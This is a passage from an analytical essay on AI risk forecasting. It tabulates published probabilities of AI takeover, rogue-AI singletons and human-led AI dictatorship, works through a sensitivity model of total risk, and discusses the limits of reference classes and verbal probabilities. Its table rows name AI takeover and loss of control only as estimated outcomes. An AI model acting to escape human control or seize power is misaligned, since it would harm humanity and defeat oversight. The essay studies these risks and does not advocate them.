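| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | None | About a century | Under 1% | Simplified calculation |
| Soares, 2022 | Future about as bad as physically possible | People can aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want | No limit | Under 0.5% | Quick guess |
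| MacAskill, 2025 | Value of the future as a share of the best feasible | Humanity survives this century | No limit | Probably under 10% | Illustrative judgement |
| Tomasik | Human control of AGI means less suffering than no control | Compares the two cases | No limit | 52% | Quick guess |
| Stafforini | Nearly the same as Tomasik's | Compares the two cases | No limit | 5% | Personal judgement |
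| Wildeford, 2023 | Singleton under a dictatorship that a human started with AI | None | By 2100 | 4% | Division of all futures |
| Wildeford, 2023 | Singleton under a rogue AI | None | By 2100 | 9% | Division of all futures |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | Overlapping guesses |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future ruined without a takeover or mass death | People build powerful AI | Ten years | 15% | Overlapping guesses |
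| Christiano, 2023 | Future ruined in any way | People build powerful AI | Ten years | 46% | Overlapping guesses |
| Contest team, 2023 | Permanent AGI catastrophe | AGI by 2070 | By 2100 | 12% | Scenario tree |
| Contest team, 2023 | The same, without loss of control | AGI by 2070 | By 2100 | 6% | Scenario tree |
| Bates | Out-of-control AGI disempowers humanity | Somebody invents AGI | No limit | 1.6% | Steps with uncertain values |
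| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | Machines surpass people at every task | No limit | Median 5%, mean 9% | Survey |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Survey |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | Catastrophe from centralised power | Practical precautions | By 2030 | Over 10% | Delphi study |
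| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | None | Ten years | Over 10% | Personal judgement |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | None | None given | About 50% | Personal judgement |
| Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | Personal judgement |

Averaging these rows would give a meaningless number. MacAskill's figure isn't a probability, and a high figure from Tomasik favors human control, while a high figure from Hubinger means a worse outlook for everyone.

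Even rows that look alike may need to be multiplied rather than averaged. Wildeford gives 4% to a human-started dictatorship, and Herd gives at most 10% to a very bad outcome under a secure ruler. Someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of a dictatorship that turns out very badly at no more than 4% × 10%, or 0.4%. Averaging them would give 7%. However, Herd's figure may be too low for this case, because Wildeford's dictator has already misused AI to gain power.

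Only Herd's row gives an estimate of how often secure rule by one person would turn out very badly. The surveys and the warnings from company researchers mostly concern the dangers of AI in general, so quoting them as evidence about dictators misapplies them.

### A worked estimate

The formula for total risk makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose the transition has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, so T is 10%. Suppose also that the controller has a 9% chance of being malevolent, which is what follows if 1% of people are malevolent and they are ten times likelier than others to gain control. A malevolent ruler produces a very bad settled period 80% of the time, and any other ruler does so 2% of the time. Then:

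S = 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09

total risk = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.18

The total is about 18%. All four inputs are invented, or follow from invented ones, so the useful part is seeing what happens when one changes and the others stay the same:

| Input | Low value | Total risk | High value | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe during the transition (10%) | 5% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
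| Malevolent ruler (9%) | 3% | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Very bad outcome under a malevolent ruler (80%) | 40% | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Very bad outcome under any other ruler (2%) | 0.5% | 17% | 50% | 57% |

The total probability is most sensitive to T. Each extra percentage point on T adds 0.91 points to the total, compared with 0.82 for other rulers, 0.70 for the chance of a malevolent ruler and 0.08 for what a malevolent ruler does. Disagreements about how terrible a sadist would be therefore have the least effect on the probability.

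The last row has the widest range because most of the dispute between Herd and cousin_it is about it. Its 2% estimate has a large effect on the total because it applies to 91% of rulers. Someone who thinks absolute power makes ordinary people monstrous, or that ordinary rulers would allow digital minds to suffer on a vast scale, could reasonably put it at 50%. That would raise the total to 57% without any change in the estimated share of sadists.

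The inputs may also depend on one another. Suppose half of all transitions are easy, with a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of producing a malevolent ruler, and half are violent, with chances of 18% and 15%. The averages are still 10% and 9%, and the total barely changes, at just under 18%. But the total is about 6% for an easy transition and 29% for a violent one. Learning which kind of transition was coming would therefore be much more useful than knowing the average, which is Bates's point again.

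The 18% applies only if one person or a small group is on course to control an obedient superintelligence. If the chance of that is 20%, this route adds 3.6 percentage points to overall p(doom). Someone who accepts everything in the example could therefore still put their p(doom) below the researchers' median of 10%, if they thought the other dangers from AI were small enough.

### No track record and too many comparisons

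No forecaster has a track record on the fate of civilisation, and even the outcome would be a weak test of anyone's estimate. Suppose one forecaster gave a 5% chance of disaster, another gave 50%, and the future went well. The first gave that result a 95% chance and the second 50%, so the evidence would favour the first by less than two to one. If the future went badly, the evidence would favour the second by ten to one, but there might be no one left to use it.

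Shorter-term forecasts can provide a partial record of forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. This can help identify who understands the pace of AI progress, but it is much less useful for identifying who can predict how a ruler would behave after two centuries without an enemy.

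When forecasters have no record of an event, they often start from a reference class, a group of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected such classes for superhuman AGI. His starting estimate for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, gave an average risk of about 0.005%, while the share of species that died out after a more capable species appeared gave 6.7%. Using a geometric average instead of an ordinary one cut the second figure to 0.5%.

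Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. With rulers, Herd can point to the generosity that abundance makes possible, and cousin_it can answer with the Congo. Freitas-Groff accepts the objection but doesn't find it very damaging, because the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. The estimate for S depends on whether someone treats past cruelty as a product of danger and need, which supports a low number, or as what people do when nobody can stop them, which supports a high one.

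### Whether a number is better than a word

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but calls "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because what happens depends on choices people haven't made yet. He was frustrated to keep hearing people at AI companies use the term fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect. He also thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is very difficult, so people choose their positions partly out of tribal loyalty and self-interest.

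Readers can make a similar mistake with a low number. A commenter on Hanania's essay observed that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism is not a reason for governments to do nothing. Similarly, a forecaster might put the chance of a very bad outcome from a human-controlled singleton at 5% because he expects developers to prevent secret loyalties, and a developer might read the 5% and decide that prevention is unnecessary.

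Stating the condition removes much of this problem. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50% if nobody made any effort. The gap of 35 percentage points is an estimate of how much people's choices matter, so the figures don't imply that the outcome is fixed. Williams also states a condition for his 70% by naming the policies he assumes are missing, but he gives no second figure for a world with those policies, so readers can't tell how much he thinks they would help.

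People can use the same words to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Christiano's "meaningful risk" is similarly unclear. He might mean 3% or 40%, so readers can't tell whether he is more worried than he was in 2023.

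Numbers also let readers find mistakes. Herd gave ranges, so readers can see that he left almost no room for mediocre outcomes. They can also work out the highest conditional risk that Caplan's 5% allows. If both had written "unlikely", nobody could have checked either claim, and readers might have assumed that the two agreed.

Precision matters more for some decisions than for others. Another commenter on Hanania's essay thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. That seems right when the choice is whether to reduce a risk, but it doesn't hold when people must choose between two dangerous arrangements. If a thousand independent holders would bring a 10% risk of something equally bad, a single controller is safer at 2% and more dangerous at 17%. None of the methods here can reliably distinguish 2% from 17%.
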